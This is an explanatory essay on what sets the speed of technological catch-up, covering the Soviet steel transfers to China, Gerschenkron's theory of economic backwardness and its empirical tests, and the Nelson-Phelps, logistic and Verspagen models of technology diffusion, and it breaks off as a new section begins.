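# Absorptive capacity and the advantages of backwardness: what sets the speed of technological catch-up

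## What catch-up speed means and what a latecomer borrows

Technological catch-up is the process by which a country or firm that enters an industry late comes to match earlier entrants. Latecomers usually buy machines, license designs, hire engineers from abroad or take rival products apart rather than reinvent what they need, and then try to get the same results as the original owners. The time this takes varies widely, and economists have disagreed about why since the early 1950s.

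Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, describe a steelmaking episode from that decade that isolates the puzzle unusually well. The Soviet Union had agreed to equip China with heavy industry under a programme called the 156 Projects. Three of the sites, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were each to get a copy of the same blast-furnace plant, Red October in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet specialists who were to train the Chinese crews arrived only in 1958, partly because the design was so new that they had to learn it themselves, and partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the crew at Baotou, but before they could move on to Tangshan the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts.

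Baotou and Tangshan therefore each had a furnace built to the same design. A foreign steel specialist who toured the sites in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers copying Soviet products without thinking, many flaws, and an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan was still running on old equipment.

Three plants could differ by luck, but Giorcelli and Li followed all 304 steel plants in the programme over four decades. When the alliance broke down, 98 of them had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. For two years, the plants with only machines did not make significantly more steel than the plants with neither. Their lead then grew to 12 per cent by the seventh year, but it later shrank and was no longer statistically detectable after twenty years. Plants with both machines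 and training were making 7.9 per cent more steel than the machine-only plants within two years, 19.1 per cent more within twenty, and 48.7 per cent more after forty.

The comparison deserves some trust because accidents did much to determine which group a plant fell into. Factory fires, floods and railway accidents on the Soviet side held up deliveries, and beforehand the three groups were similar in output, workforce and trend. Giorcelli and Li also looked for differences in input quotas, managers' incentives and political connections, and found none. But these were state plants working to output targets, and nobody there had bought a machine in the hope of a profit. The figures also show only the gaps in output between groups of plants, not when any plant reached the output it was designed for.

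Cases from market economies are harder to interpret. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, had a factory at Skellefteå with a nameplate capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, but it delivered less than 1 GWh in 2023, Argus Media reported in September 2024. Northvolt's Chinese machine supplier, Wuxi Lead, also supplies CATL, BYD, Tesla and Samsung SDI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Absurdity! Blaming Northvolt's Collapse on China* (2026). The newspaper is a Chinese state publication with an obvious interest in clearing the machinery of blame, and a shared supplier does not prove identical machines. The cause of the failure is still in dispute. Inexperienced crews, weak management, unsuitable materials and a shortage of cash are all plausible, and there is no closely matched company to compare with Northvolt to help choose between them.

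### The frontier, the gap and two kinds of knowledge

The frontier is the best technology, or the highest productivity, in use anywhere at a given time. Soviet blast furnaces were at the frontier in the 1950s, and Chinese plants received them before even some Soviet factories did. The gap is the distance between a follower's productivity or technology and the frontier. It can reopen even if the follower does nothing wrong. During the 1960s the basic oxygen process became the dominant way to make steel, and a steelworks that had mastered only its 1957 equipment was behind again. In this process, steelmakers blow oxygen through molten pig iron to lower its carbon content. *Technological Change and Opportunities for Development as a Moving Target* (Perez, 1999) applies the phrase "moving target" to development as a whole.

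A latecomer is a country or firm that enters an industry after others have developed its technology. It need not be poor. Northvolt, a latecomer to batteries, was based in one of the world's richest countries. Borrowed know-how is what a latecomer takes over from others by purchase, licence, hiring, copying or study.

Some of that know-how is codified, meaning it is recorded in documents, drawings, formulas or software. According to Enos and Park's *The Adoption and Diffusion of Imported Technology*, a country must usually import at least patents, blueprints, and manuals for designers and operators before it can build a plant. Tacit knowledge is what people use in practice but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words. A furnace hand who can tell from the colour of the metal that a batch is going wrong may be able to teach a newcomer that judgement only by working beside him for some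 months. A United Nations University chapter, *The relevance of innovation studies*, treats the written knowledge in a licence as insufficient for successful imitation. The imitator also needs the tacit knowledge, which it can usually get from the innovating firm.

The Chinese result separates the effect of training from that of machines, but it does not measure what tacit knowledge is worth, because it cannot distinguish knowledge that is hard to write down from knowledge that could have been written down but was never handed over. Some of what the Soviet trainers taught was codified, including mathematics, physics and chemistry. They also introduced a sampling routine that cut the time needed to determine the composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so that crews could correct a batch in progress instead of scrapping it at the end. Somebody could have written that routine down and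 sent it to Tangshan. The experts also took technical materials with them when they left in 1960.

### Four dates that "catching up" can mean

People who say that a latecomer has caught up may have any of four events in mind, and decades can lie between them.

The earliest date is usually that of the first working copy, when the furnace taps iron or the line turns out a cell that holds a charge. Money and a willing seller can bring this date forward a great deal. Giorcelli and Li cite an estimate that Chinese industrial technology was a century behind that of developed nations in 1949 and had reached a comparable level ten years later. That may be a fair description of the machines on the factory floor, but it doesn't account for the scrap heap at Tangshan, which was part of the same industry.

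A plant reaches normal yield when it makes its design output with no more waste than an experienced producer would have. Tangshan had a working copy but not normal yield, and so did Northvolt, which produced less than a sixteenth of its nameplate capacity.

A latecomer reaches competitive cost when it can sell at the going price without subsidy or protection. That date depends on wages, energy and materials as well as on skill, and cotton spinning shows how far it can be from the other dates. India had its first cotton mill 46 years after Britain's of 1771, according to a table in Parman's *The Great Divergence* (2018). Yet in 1910 one New England mill operative did as much work as nearly six Indian ones, by Gregory Clark's count in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). A mill with output per worker far below normal could still compete if wages were low enough, because an operative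 who does a sixth of the work for a sixth of the wage costs the owner the same per yard of cloth.

Clark attributed the difference between operatives to local culture and rejected technology, management and training as causes. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that catch-up is mainly about knowledge. The Chinese steel evidence shows that training can matter a good deal where culture is held constant. It does not refute Clark, because all 304 plants were in one country and comparing them cannot pick up differences between national cultures.

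The last date is when the latecomer can independently design the successor to the technology it borrowed. Chinese steel again gives an unusually direct test, because China was cut off from Soviet help after 1960 and was under a Western embargo until at least 1978. Plants that had received the training went on to develop and adopt the basic oxygen process at home, and were substantially more likely to use it than plants that had received only machines. The machine-only plants were no more likely to use it than plants that had received nothing.

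The dates do not have to arrive in this order. Northvolt's assets included what Evertiq's *Lyten completes acquisition of Northvolt Sweden* (2026) describes as Europe's largest battery research and development centre, so the company was working on future cells while its factory struggled to make current ones. (Lyten, the battery company that bought the plant, planned commercial production there for the second half of 2026.)

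A theory can therefore be right about one date and wrong about another. The theory that access to machines decides how fast a latecomer catches up fits the Chinese evidence on the first working copy fairly well, since Tangshan received a modern furnace and ran it, while Taiyuan never received one. It explains yield badly and the next generation of technology not at all. The measures also diverge when whole economies are compared. Clark and Feenstra studied the divergence between rich and poor countries in the late nineteenth century and concluded that poor countries had no special trouble getting the new technologies of the Industrial Revolution, but did have trouble employing labour effectively. Technology could therefore spread fast, as measured by first mills and first railways, while poor countries fell behind in output per worker.

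### Two ways to measure speed

Catch-up speed is the rate at which a follower closes the gap with the frontier. Economists express it in two ways, one of which is growth relative to the frontier. If the follower's productivity L grows at rate g_L and the frontier's productivity F grows at rate g_F, the ratio L/F grows at roughly g_L − g_F a year. A follower that grows only as fast as the frontier therefore has a catch-up speed of zero, even if its productivity is growing quickly.

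The other is years of lag: how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. With steady frontier growth the lag in years is

T = ln(F/L) / ln(1 + g_F)

Take a follower at half the frontier's productivity, with the frontier growing at 2 per cent a year. The follower is 35 years behind. Its position ten years later depends on its own growth rate:

| Follower's growth per year | Share of frontier after 10 years | Years of lag after 10 years |
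|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 35.0 |
| 3% | 55% | 30.1 |
| 5% | 67% | 20.4 |

The follower in the middle row is catching up on both measures, but the absolute gap between it and the frontier has widened. If the frontier began at 100 and the follower at 50, they are now at about 122 and 67, so the gap has grown from 50 to nearly 55. If these levels are plotted on a linear scale, the two lines move apart.

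The measures can also give very different impressions of the same gap. In an industry where the frontier improves by 20 per cent a year, a follower at half the frontier's productivity is 3.8 years behind, compared with 35 years in the slow industry. The lag is shorter because the frontier moves faster, not because the follower is more skilled.

Historians of early industry rely on years of lag because calculating them requires only dates, not productivity data. In Parman's table, the United States was 28 years behind Britain with the Watt steam engine but 5 years behind with the steam railway, while Mexico was 43 and 48 years behind. So a country has no single lag, even within one century and one family of machines. These lags record when an innovation spread to a country, which is closest to the first of the four dates. They don't measure how long the country took to run it well.

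### Countries, firms and industries

Researchers have proposed three families of theory to explain the speed of catch-up. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, argued in 1952 that being behind can itself speed a country's industrial growth. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in papers of 1989 and 1990, held that a firm can use only the outside knowledge that its prior knowledge equips it to use. The third family, the capability accounts, came from researchers who analyzed industries by studying individual plants in Latin America and Asia in the late 1970s and the 1980s. They held that people need time, practice and deliberate spending to build the skill of running and changing production.

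Results at one of these levels cannot simply be added up to give results at the next. Cohen and Levinthal saw this inside the firm. As van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) explain in *Absorptive Capacity*, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends not only on its employees' abilities but also on how the firm distributes expertise and who talks to whom. A firm that hires a team of experts, or buys their company, does not quickly acquire what they could do in their old setting.

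Fast growth in a country is weak evidence that its firms learn fast, partly because average output also rises when workers move to more productive sectors. Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit and a factory worker 4, and four workers in five are on farms. Average output is 1.6. If workers move until half are in factories, the average rises by 56 per cent to 2.5, although no farm or factory has improved. Fast learning in a few firms is no better as evidence that the whole country is growing fast, since those firms may employ few of its workers. The 156 Projects accounted for 5.5 million workers, which was almost 40 per cent of China's industrial employment in 1952 but only 3 per cent of its workforce.

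The same projects can benefit plants over the long run but harm the counties that host them. Giorcelli and Li found that trained plants did better than similar untrained plants for forty years, and that establishments that supplied the trained plants or bought from them also gained. They also cite Heblich and colleagues, who compared host counties with similar counties that had no project and found negative long-run spillovers on local production, because the host counties had become overspecialised.

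## Why being behind can speed industrial growth

Alexander Gerschenkron, a professor at Harvard, wrote the founding essay of this theory in 1951 for a conference in Chicago. The 25-page essay became the opening chapter of a book of essays in 1962. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) traces the central ideas of his later career to it.

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) begins with Marx's generalisation that an industrial country shows a less developed one a picture of its own future. Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. He agreed that Germany had followed England's earlier road, but argued that a country that starts late may develop quite differently because it is late. His main proposition was that when a backward country finally launched industrialisation, the process often differed in speed and in kind from that of more advanced countries.

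Gerschenkron used "backward" as a relative term. Historians have often judged Britain and France to be about level in the eighteenth century. In this sense, France became backward when British industry took off in the 1760s, although nothing in France had got worse.

### From a backlog to a spurt

The argument starts from the backlog of technology that other countries already use and the latecomer does not. The latecomer need not pay to invent any of it and can go straight to the newest version. Munro (2013), in the lecture notes *Russia*, adds that by the late nineteenth century Western makers had improved their machines and cut their prices, and that Russia could borrow French, British, Belgian and German money to buy them. A country with little industry also has few owners and users of old equipment to resist its replacement, a point related to Thorstein Veblen's earlier account of the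 disadvantages of industrializing first.

A backlog of unadopted technology creates what Gerschenkron called tension, the contrast between the economy a country has and the one it could have. The larger the backlog, the more the country stands to gain from industrialising. Military rivalry can make the contrast hard to ignore. Russia's defeat by Britain, France and Turkey in the Crimean War of 1853–56 made it clear that the country's security depended on industry.

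Serfdom was the main obstacle to industrial growth in Russia. Serfs could not leave the estate without buying the lord's permission, so factories could not easily draw workers from the land. The tsar abolished serfdom in 1861, but in Gerschenkron's view the state bungled the reform and much of the obstacle remained.

Gerschenkron expected the tension to overcome the obstacles in a jump, which he called the great spurt, rather than gradually. His reason was that industrial investments depend on one another and many of them come only in large units. A steelworks needs a railway to bring ore, the railway needs steel and freight, and a half-built railway earns very little. A small start would therefore bring too little benefit to be worth the struggle, so industry barely grows until a large start becomes possible. The spurt appears as a kink on a graph of industrial output, and Gerschenkron held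 that the kink was sharper in more backward countries.

St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, puts the annual growth of industrial output, in round figures, at 2 to 3 per cent in Britain during its Industrial Revolution, about 6 per cent in Germany, and 8 per cent in Russia in the 1890s. At 2.5 per cent, output doubles in 28 years, at 6 per cent in 12, and at 8 per cent in 9.

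Gerschenkron did not resolve a difficulty in his argument. The spurt comes when the expected gains outweigh the obstacles, and the gains grow with backwardness. But he also defined a backward country as one that lacks the conditions for industry, so the obstacles grow with backwardness too. The argument does not determine which grows faster, so a very backward country could have the most to gain and still wait the longest.

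### Six propositions and the substitutes for what is missing

In its finished form, the theory has six propositions, which Lin (2016) sets out in full in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*. All six compare countries by how backward they were when they began to industrialise. Producers' goods, in the third row below, are things such as steel and machinery that firms buy to make other things.

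| Feature | In a more backward country | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Manufacturing is likelier to start with a sudden spurt at a high rate of growth | The backlog is larger and the technology in it more productive |
| Size | Plants and firms are larger | Modern heavy equipment comes in large units, and managers are scarce |
| Type of goods | Producers' goods matter more than consumers' goods | Technology was advancing fastest in steel and engineering |
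| Consumption | Households come under more pressure to consume less | The country has to free savings for investment |
| Institutions | Banks or the state do more, and use more compulsion | Private capital and entrepreneurs are scarce |
| Agriculture | Farms do less to provide a growing market for industry | Farm labour productivity rises slowly |

In the fifth proposition, Gerschenkron argued that a latecomer can industrialise without capital, entrepreneurs and people willing to work for wages, even if Britain industrialised because it had them. The latecomer can find substitutes for these prerequisites, meaning other institutions that do the same job.

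In Britain, private savings were enough to start industry, and factory owners then financed growth from their profits. German firms needed more capital than they could raise in this way. Investment banks lent it to them and helped run them, supplying some of the missing business leadership. In France the Crédit Mobilier, under the Pereire brothers, had a similar purpose. Russia was too poor for banks to play this role, and in the 1890s the state took it on under Sergei Witte. The state subsidised firms, placed orders with them and built the Trans-Siberian Railway.

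A substitute could also become unnecessary. As German companies grew, they relied less on the banks. In Russia's second burst of growth, from 1906 to 1914, banks took over much of what the treasury had done in the first. Gerschenkron concluded that industrialisation can produce its own prerequisites. Capital markets and experienced managers may be missing when growth begins and develop as a result of it.

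St John objects that Gerschenkron never explained how this happens. Somebody has to notice that entrepreneurs are scarce, decide that a bank or a ministry should stand in for them, and find capable people to staff it. Prices could signal which inputs are scarce, but Gerschenkron relied mostly on decisions by governments and financiers. In his account, the spurt therefore depends on whether a few powerful people want it and can organise it, and his theory gives no way to predict either.

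### Machines in place of workers

Gerschenkron expected latecomers to use a lot of machinery per worker, even though wages in poor countries are low, because he thought labour suited to factory work was not cheap there. Many Russian workers were still tied to the land and took factory jobs only to earn money to take back to the village. They lacked the skills and habits that a factory depends on. Munro reports Gerschenkron's view that skilled labour, rather than capital, was the scarcest input in an economy like Russia's.

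A mill hand who earns a third of the British wage but does a quarter of the work costs the owner a third more per unit of output. Gaps in work per head could be even wider. Gregory Clark found that one New England mill operative did the work of nearly six in India. An owner may therefore gain by buying a machine that replaces several workers, even where wages are low. Similar reasoning led owners to build large plants, since one big works under a foreign-trained manager needs fewer managers than ten small ones.

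The history does not clearly support him. St John points out that low wages in early nineteenth-century France discouraged the use of British machines, and cites the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that expensive labour led the British to mechanise. Low pay did not always mean high labour costs, and St John finds no real evidence that labour costs explain why latecomers built large plants, which governments had many other reasons to favour.

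Even where the arithmetic holds, machines save only some kinds of skill. A modern blast furnace needs fewer labourers for each tonne of iron, but it still needs people who can judge the charge, find a fault and plan repairs. A latecomer that chooses such a plant therefore needs a few very good workers instead of many disciplined ones. St John argues similarly that if managers are so scarce, it is strange to build the large, sophisticated plants that are hardest to run.

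*The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* (2022) describes Gerschenkron as stressing capital over knowledge, on the assumption that learning is fairly easy once the money is there. This is a little unfair, because he named skill as a scarce input and saw advanced countries as sources of technical assistance and skilled labour as well as machinery. But he did not explain how local people learn from foreigners or how long it takes them. Tangshan had the large modern furnace, the borrowed design and the determined state that his theory requires, but it lacked the training that Baotou received from the Soviets. Gerschenkron could count the trainers as one more thing to borrow, but then the speed of catch-up depends on how well a latecomer can borrow skill, which he did not examine.

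### Barsby's test and what came after

For most of two decades, Gerschenkron's propositions rested on case studies. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test. It covered European countries that began to industrialise rapidly in the nineteenth century, including France, Germany, Denmark, Italy and Russia. He left out England because it had no more advanced country to borrow technology from. He kept France because Gerschenkron had used it to develop the theory, although it was not clear that France had ever had a spurt of industrial growth.

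Gerschenkron had given no formula for backwardness, so Barsby chose three measures. Two compared each country with England just before that country's spurt, one by income per head and the other by the share of workers in agriculture. The third was how late the spurt began. He then ranked the countries by backwardness and by how they developed over the following one and two decades. He compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

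He could test only three of the six propositions, because data on plant size and consumption were too poor and the role of banks and the state is hard to quantify. As predicted, more backward countries had faster manufacturing growth and put more weight on producers' goods. The proposition about agriculture failed, because backwardness was not associated with slower growth in output per farm worker.

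Two further results in Barsby's footnotes complicate the successes. Countries that started later already had a higher share of producers' goods in manufacturing when their spurts began (a coefficient of 0.94), so the spurt cannot fully explain their emphasis on steel and machinery. They also started with less manufacturing output per head (a coefficient of −0.89), which makes high percentage growth easier. Adding one unit per head is 10 per cent growth for a country that makes 10, but only 2 per cent for one that makes 50. Gerschenkron meant more than this arithmetic, but a ranking of growth rates cannot separate the two.

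The sample was also tiny. It apparently had six countries, since that number fits both coefficients and the significance levels Barsby reported for them. With six countries, a coefficient of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two countries adjacent in rank. Reclassifying a single doubtful case, such as France, could change the result considerably.

Gerschenkron's theory did worse outside Europe. *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied…* (Gardiner, 2022) reports that Barsby tried it on non-European countries in 1973 and concluded that it could not be successfully extended to them. The essay, which won a school prize, repeats the exercise for five countries, using the United States as the standard. Its evidence is slight, with rough data and debatable starting dates, but the figures are easy to inspect.

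| Country | Start of spurt | Backwardness by income (5 = most backward) | Manufacturing output ten years later (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1935 | 1 | 195 |
| Brazil | 1935 | 2 | 189 |
| South Africa | 1916 | 3 | 200 |
| India | 1982 | 4 | 139 |
| China | 1980 | 5 | 463 |

Gardiner found no positive relationship on any of his measures. The rank correlation between backwardness and manufacturing growth, calculated from his ranks, is 0.3 by income, −0.1 by employment in agriculture and −0.4 by lateness. With only five countries, a correlation would have to be about 0.9 to pass a conventional one-sided test of significance, so even the signs of these figures are weak evidence. A more useful comparison is between China and India, the two most backward countries on all three measures. China grew fastest and India grew slowest. Gardiner attributes India's result to reforms that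 left much of conventional industry alone. It was still very hard for firms to close or lay off workers, and the government still reserved most labour-intensive industries for small companies.

India may well have still had obstacles to clear, as a defender of Gerschenkron could say. But if fast growth is the only sign that a country has cleared them, no slow-growing country can count as evidence against the theory.

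### The countries that never had a spurt

The way countries were selected weakens the theory more than the small samples do. Gerschenkron compared countries that had industrialised, or had at least begun to, and Barsby's method required every country to have a starting date. Both comparisons therefore left out countries where the tension never overcame the obstacles, because they had no spurt to measure.

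Looking only at countries that had a spurt can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a moderately backward country has a 60 per cent chance of a spurt, in which it grows at 5 per cent a year, and a very backward country has a 20 per cent chance of a spurt at 8 per cent. Countries without a spurt grow at 1 per cent. Among countries that have a spurt, the more backward ones grow faster, as Gerschenkron said. But across all countries, average growth is 3.4 per cent for the moderately backward and 2.4 per cent for the very backward, because the very backward are less likely to have a spurt.

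Lin concludes that backwardness seems in practice to have been a disadvantage for most countries. Throughout the twentieth century, more than four countries in five had an income per head of half the American level or less. Lin counts 28 economies whose income per head rose by more than ten percentage points as a share of the American level between 1950 and 2008, and three of those were small oil producers. South Korea rose from 9 per cent of the American level to 63 per cent, while Bolivia fell from 20 per cent to 9.

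Many of these countries had used Gerschenkron's substitutes. After the Second World War, a large number of governments mobilised capital for heavy industry, with measures that Lin likens to those of the most backward European countries in the nineteenth century. Typically, investment drove a period of fast growth, which was followed by long stagnation and repeated crises.

Gerschenkron did write about Austria as a failed case and about Bulgaria, where no great spurt took place, although Fishlow notes that Austria's failure was not central to his theory. His defenders can also point out that his main proposition, as he worded it, concerns industrialisation once a country has launched it, so Bolivia's decline does not contradict it. This defence works, but it makes the theory much less useful to a government that wants to know whether its own country will catch up.

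The choice among Barsby's measures of backwardness matters little for ranking European countries, because his comparisons with England gave nearly the same order as the starting dates did. St John's objection to the concept itself is harder to answer. Gerschenkron defined backwardness by what a country lacked compared with Britain, but he wrote very little about Britain's Industrial Revolution, and historians still disagree about its causes and about whether British labour was abundant or scarce. Without knowing what the prerequisites were in Britain, nobody can be sure that German banks substituted for one of them.

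The definition of a spurt is also loose. Gerschenkron required a sudden rise in industrial growth that continued through an international recession, to rule out an ordinary boom. Barsby found that condition easy to meet, because brief recessions came every few years.

Gerschenkron claimed less for the scheme than some of his followers did. In 1967 he told the Economic History Association that it would not work as well worldwide, because societies, politics, resources and the available technology differed too much. He also did not think it determined every outcome within Europe. Italy's industry grew by 6.7 per cent a year from 1896 to 1908, which he thought slow for so backward a country. He blamed a government that had favoured textiles and iron over engineering, and railways that Italy had built too early to stimulate the industrial spurt. On St John's round figures, 6.7 per cent falls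 between the rates for Germany and Russia, which is where Gerschenkron's ranking puts Italy. His explanation may be right, but each exception of this kind makes the general rule harder to test.

### What the theory predicts about speed

These limits make the prediction fairly narrow. Among countries that have begun a spurt, those that started further behind should see faster growth in manufacturing and mining, and a larger increase over their earlier rate. The advantage should fade as a country catches up, because the backlog of technology to adopt shrinks. Gerschenkron gave no figure for how much extra growth a given gap should bring, and later economists had to supply the equations.

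The speed of catch-up is the difference between a country's productivity growth and the frontier's over the same period. Comparing Russia's industrial growth of 8 per cent in the 1890s with Britain's 2 or 3 per cent about a century earlier does not measure it, because the periods differ and output also rises when a country adds workers and machines. Growth figures also depend on which year's prices are used. Gerschenkron showed in 1951 that the Soviet Union's growth figures for machinery were too high because they used the prices of 1926–27. In an industrialising country, the goods whose output rises fastest tend to become cheaper, so the old prices give them too much weight.

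Industry can also grow quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind. Munro describes Russia's advanced heavy industry as a few foreign-owned islands in a vast agrarian sea, and he does not think Russia had become a major industrial power by 1914, even on the scale of Belgium or Italy.

"Catching up" can mean any of four dates, and Gerschenkron's theory bears most directly on the date of the first working copy, which a determined bank or ministry can bring forward. He did not estimate how long a crew needs to reach normal yield, or when a latecomer will be able to compete without subsidy or design the next generation of equipment. He also did not distinguish industries by how hard they are to learn. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) suggests why this distinction could matter. In its model, latecomers converge on the leaders in activities that need little specialised knowledge,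 but above a certain threshold of required capability, experienced producers learn faster than newcomers and the gap widens.

Industrial growth in a backward country also does not speed up on any fixed timetable. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 and abolished serfdom in 1861, but its industrial spurt did not begin until the 1890s.

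## Models that join the gap to the follower's skills

From the 1960s onwards, economists wrote equations for how much extra growth a technology gap should bring the follower. Most of these equations multiply the gap by some measure of the follower's ability to learn. They look similar but treat very large gaps differently. In some, a poor country always ends up growing as fast as the frontier, while in others it can fall behind forever.

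### A gap that settles at a constant size

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with the observation that American farmers with more education tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. A farmer who can follow a technical journal is better at telling promising ideas from bad ones, so he takes less risk by adopting early. A less educated farmer is wise to wait until he has seen the technique prove profitable on someone else's land. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

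In their simplest model, an economy uses the technology that was available some years ago, and the lag is shorter if its managers are better educated. They were dissatisfied with this model because the lag did not depend on how profitable the unused techniques were, and because more education would shorten it immediately.

Their other model has lasted much better. Let a be the follower's share of frontier productivity, L/F. The follower grows at the rate

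g_L = φ(F/L − 1) = φ(1/a − 1)

where φ is a rate that rises with education. The term in brackets is the proportional gap, which is 1 for a follower at half the frontier's productivity and 3 for a follower at a quarter. If φ is 0.02, the follower grows by 2 per cent a year at half and by 6 per cent at a quarter.

Nelson and Phelps defined F as the level technology would reach if every available technique spread instantly, so even the leading country was some way behind it. Economists who compare countries usually replace F with the leading country's productivity, which they can estimate.

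The follower's share of the frontier grows at its own growth rate minus the frontier's, or φ(1/a − 1) − g_F. The share stops changing when this is zero, which happens at

a* = φ / (φ + g_F)

A follower below a* has a large gap, grows faster than the frontier and rises towards a*. A follower above a* grows more slowly than the frontier and slips back towards it. So wherever the follower starts, it ends at the same share and then grows exactly as fast as the frontier. Multiplying the growth rate of the share by the share itself gives the speed of this movement:

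change in a per year = (φ + g_F)(a* − a)

Each year the follower covers a fixed fraction, φ + g_F, of the remaining distance to a*. If φ and frontier growth, g_F, are both 2 per cent, a* is 0.5 and the fraction is 4 per cent.

Education changes the level at which the follower settles but not its long-run growth. Raising φ from 0.02 to 0.04 lifts the final share from one half to two thirds, and the follower grows faster only during the transition. The benefit also depends on the frontier moving, because if F stood still, a country with any education would eventually close the whole gap and more schooling would only speed this up. Nelson and Phelps used this to criticise the usual practice of treating education as another input to production, like machinery, that would be worth having even if technology never changed.

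### When distance makes borrowing harder

The Nelson–Phelps rule predicts implausibly fast growth for very poor countries. A follower with a tenth of the frontier's productivity has a proportional gap of 9, so with φ at 0.02 it should grow by 18 per cent a year. Giving poor countries a very small φ avoids this, but their productivity still eventually grows as fast as the frontier's.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of their 2005 handbook chapter, compared the rule with a logistic one, which takes its name from the S-shaped curve of growth that it produces. Leaving out the follower's own inventions, the rule is

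g_L = c(1 − a)

where c also rises with education. The only change from the Nelson–Phelps rule is that the proportional gap has been multiplied by a. Near the frontier a is close to 1 and the change hardly matters. Far behind it the effect is large, because growth can never exceed c however wide the gap becomes.

The share now grows at c(1 − a) − g_F and settles at

a* = 1 − g_F / c

provided that c is greater than g_F. If c is smaller, the follower can never grow as fast as the frontier, and its share shrinks towards zero.

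Suppose the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year and the follower starts at a quarter of its productivity. A Nelson–Phelps follower with φ = 0.02 and a logistic follower with c = 0.04 both converge to half the frontier's productivity, so a* = 0.5. To reach 0.4 of the frontier's productivity, the Nelson–Phelps follower must reduce its distance from a* from 0.25 to 0.10. That distance shrinks at 4 per cent a year, so this takes ln(2.5)/0.04, or about 23 years. For the logistic follower, a/(a* − a) grows at a steady rate of c − g_F, or 2 per cent a year. It has to rise from 1 to 4, which takes ln(4)/0.02, or about 69 years.

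| Years from start | Nelson–Phelps, φ = 0.02 | Logistic, c = 0.04 | Logistic, c = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 25 | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| 50 | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 44% | 12% |

The difference is greatest at the start. The Nelson–Phelps follower initially grows at 6 per cent, four percentage points faster than the frontier, while the logistic follower grows at 3 per cent, one point faster. The follower in the last column never grows as fast as the frontier, although its productivity rises every year.

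Which rule applies depends on what imitation costs a country that is very far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel show this by adapting a model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, in which imitation becomes more expensive as the follower approaches the leader. In the original model, the cost falls towards zero as the follower's technology falls further behind the leader's, so every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, as under the Nelson–Phelps rule. Benhabib and Spiegel obtained the logistic rule by giving the cost a fixed minimum. Education lowers this minimum, but a country with too little education cannot copy fast enough to keep up.

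There are at least two reasons to expect such a minimum. Frontier machines may suit countries with plenty of capital and skilled workers and be of little use elsewhere. Techniques may also spread through contact between people who already use them and people who don't, and a country with few users has few such contacts.

It is hard to tell the two rules apart using real growth records. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. They estimated that South Korea's rose from 25 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 61 per cent in 1995. The logistic rule reproduces that rise if c is about 0.07, and the Nelson–Phelps rule does so if φ is a little over 0.03. Either rule can therefore fit data from two dates for one country, and their forecasts differ most for the countries that are furthest behind.

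### A spillover that rises and then falls

Under the logistic rule a wider gap stops helping, but it never does harm. Bart Verspagen, an economist who works on technology and growth, went further in 1991 with a model in which the inflow of knowledge eventually declines. Wamae (2006), in *Why Technological Spillovers elude Developing Countries*, sets it out. The model measures the gap G as the natural logarithm of the frontier country's stock of knowledge divided by the follower's, and the spillover adds to the growth of the follower's stock at the rate

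S = αG e^(−G/δ)

The first part, αG, is the potential spillover, which grows with the gap. The exponential part is the fraction the follower can absorb, which shrinks as the gap grows. A larger δ, the follower's learning capability, makes this fraction shrink more slowly. The product is greatest when G equals δ.

The table compares the growth that a follower would get from borrowing under this rule and the two earlier ones, assuming that α = 0.1, δ = 1, and productivity and knowledge are the same thing.

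| Follower's share of frontier | Nelson–Phelps, φ = 0.02 | Logistic, c = 0.04 | Verspagen, α = 0.1, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 38.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% |

Suppose now that the frontier country's own efforts raise its knowledge 2 percentage points a year faster than the follower's own efforts raise the follower's. The gap stays constant when the spillover also adds 2 per cent a year to the follower's knowledge. With these numbers, that happens when the follower has either 77 or 8 per cent of the frontier's knowledge. A follower that starts above 8 per cent ends at 77 per cent, but one that starts below 8 per cent receives too small a spillover to keep up, and the spillover shrinks as it falls further behind.

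Two countries can therefore have the same learning capability, yet one keeps up and the other falls behind because it started slightly further back. This cannot happen under the logistic rule, where a country's skills alone determine whether it keeps up. Skills matter in Verspagen's model too. If δ is 0.5 instead of 1, the spillover never exceeds 1.8 per cent, so the follower falls behind from any starting point.

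Verspagen held δ fixed, but Wamae defined it as the share of the population with technical skills and let it change. Wamae also added emigration, which takes away more skilled people when the gap is wide, so a government that trains engineers may lose them if they have no inventive work at home. Wamae simulated the model with assumed values for training, population growth and emigration, so the results show how a country could be trapped this way but don't estimate how many countries are.

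### Why a wider gap can demand more skill

So far, the logistic rule has rested on an assumption about costs. In *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) derive nearly the same rule from what happens inside an economy's industries.

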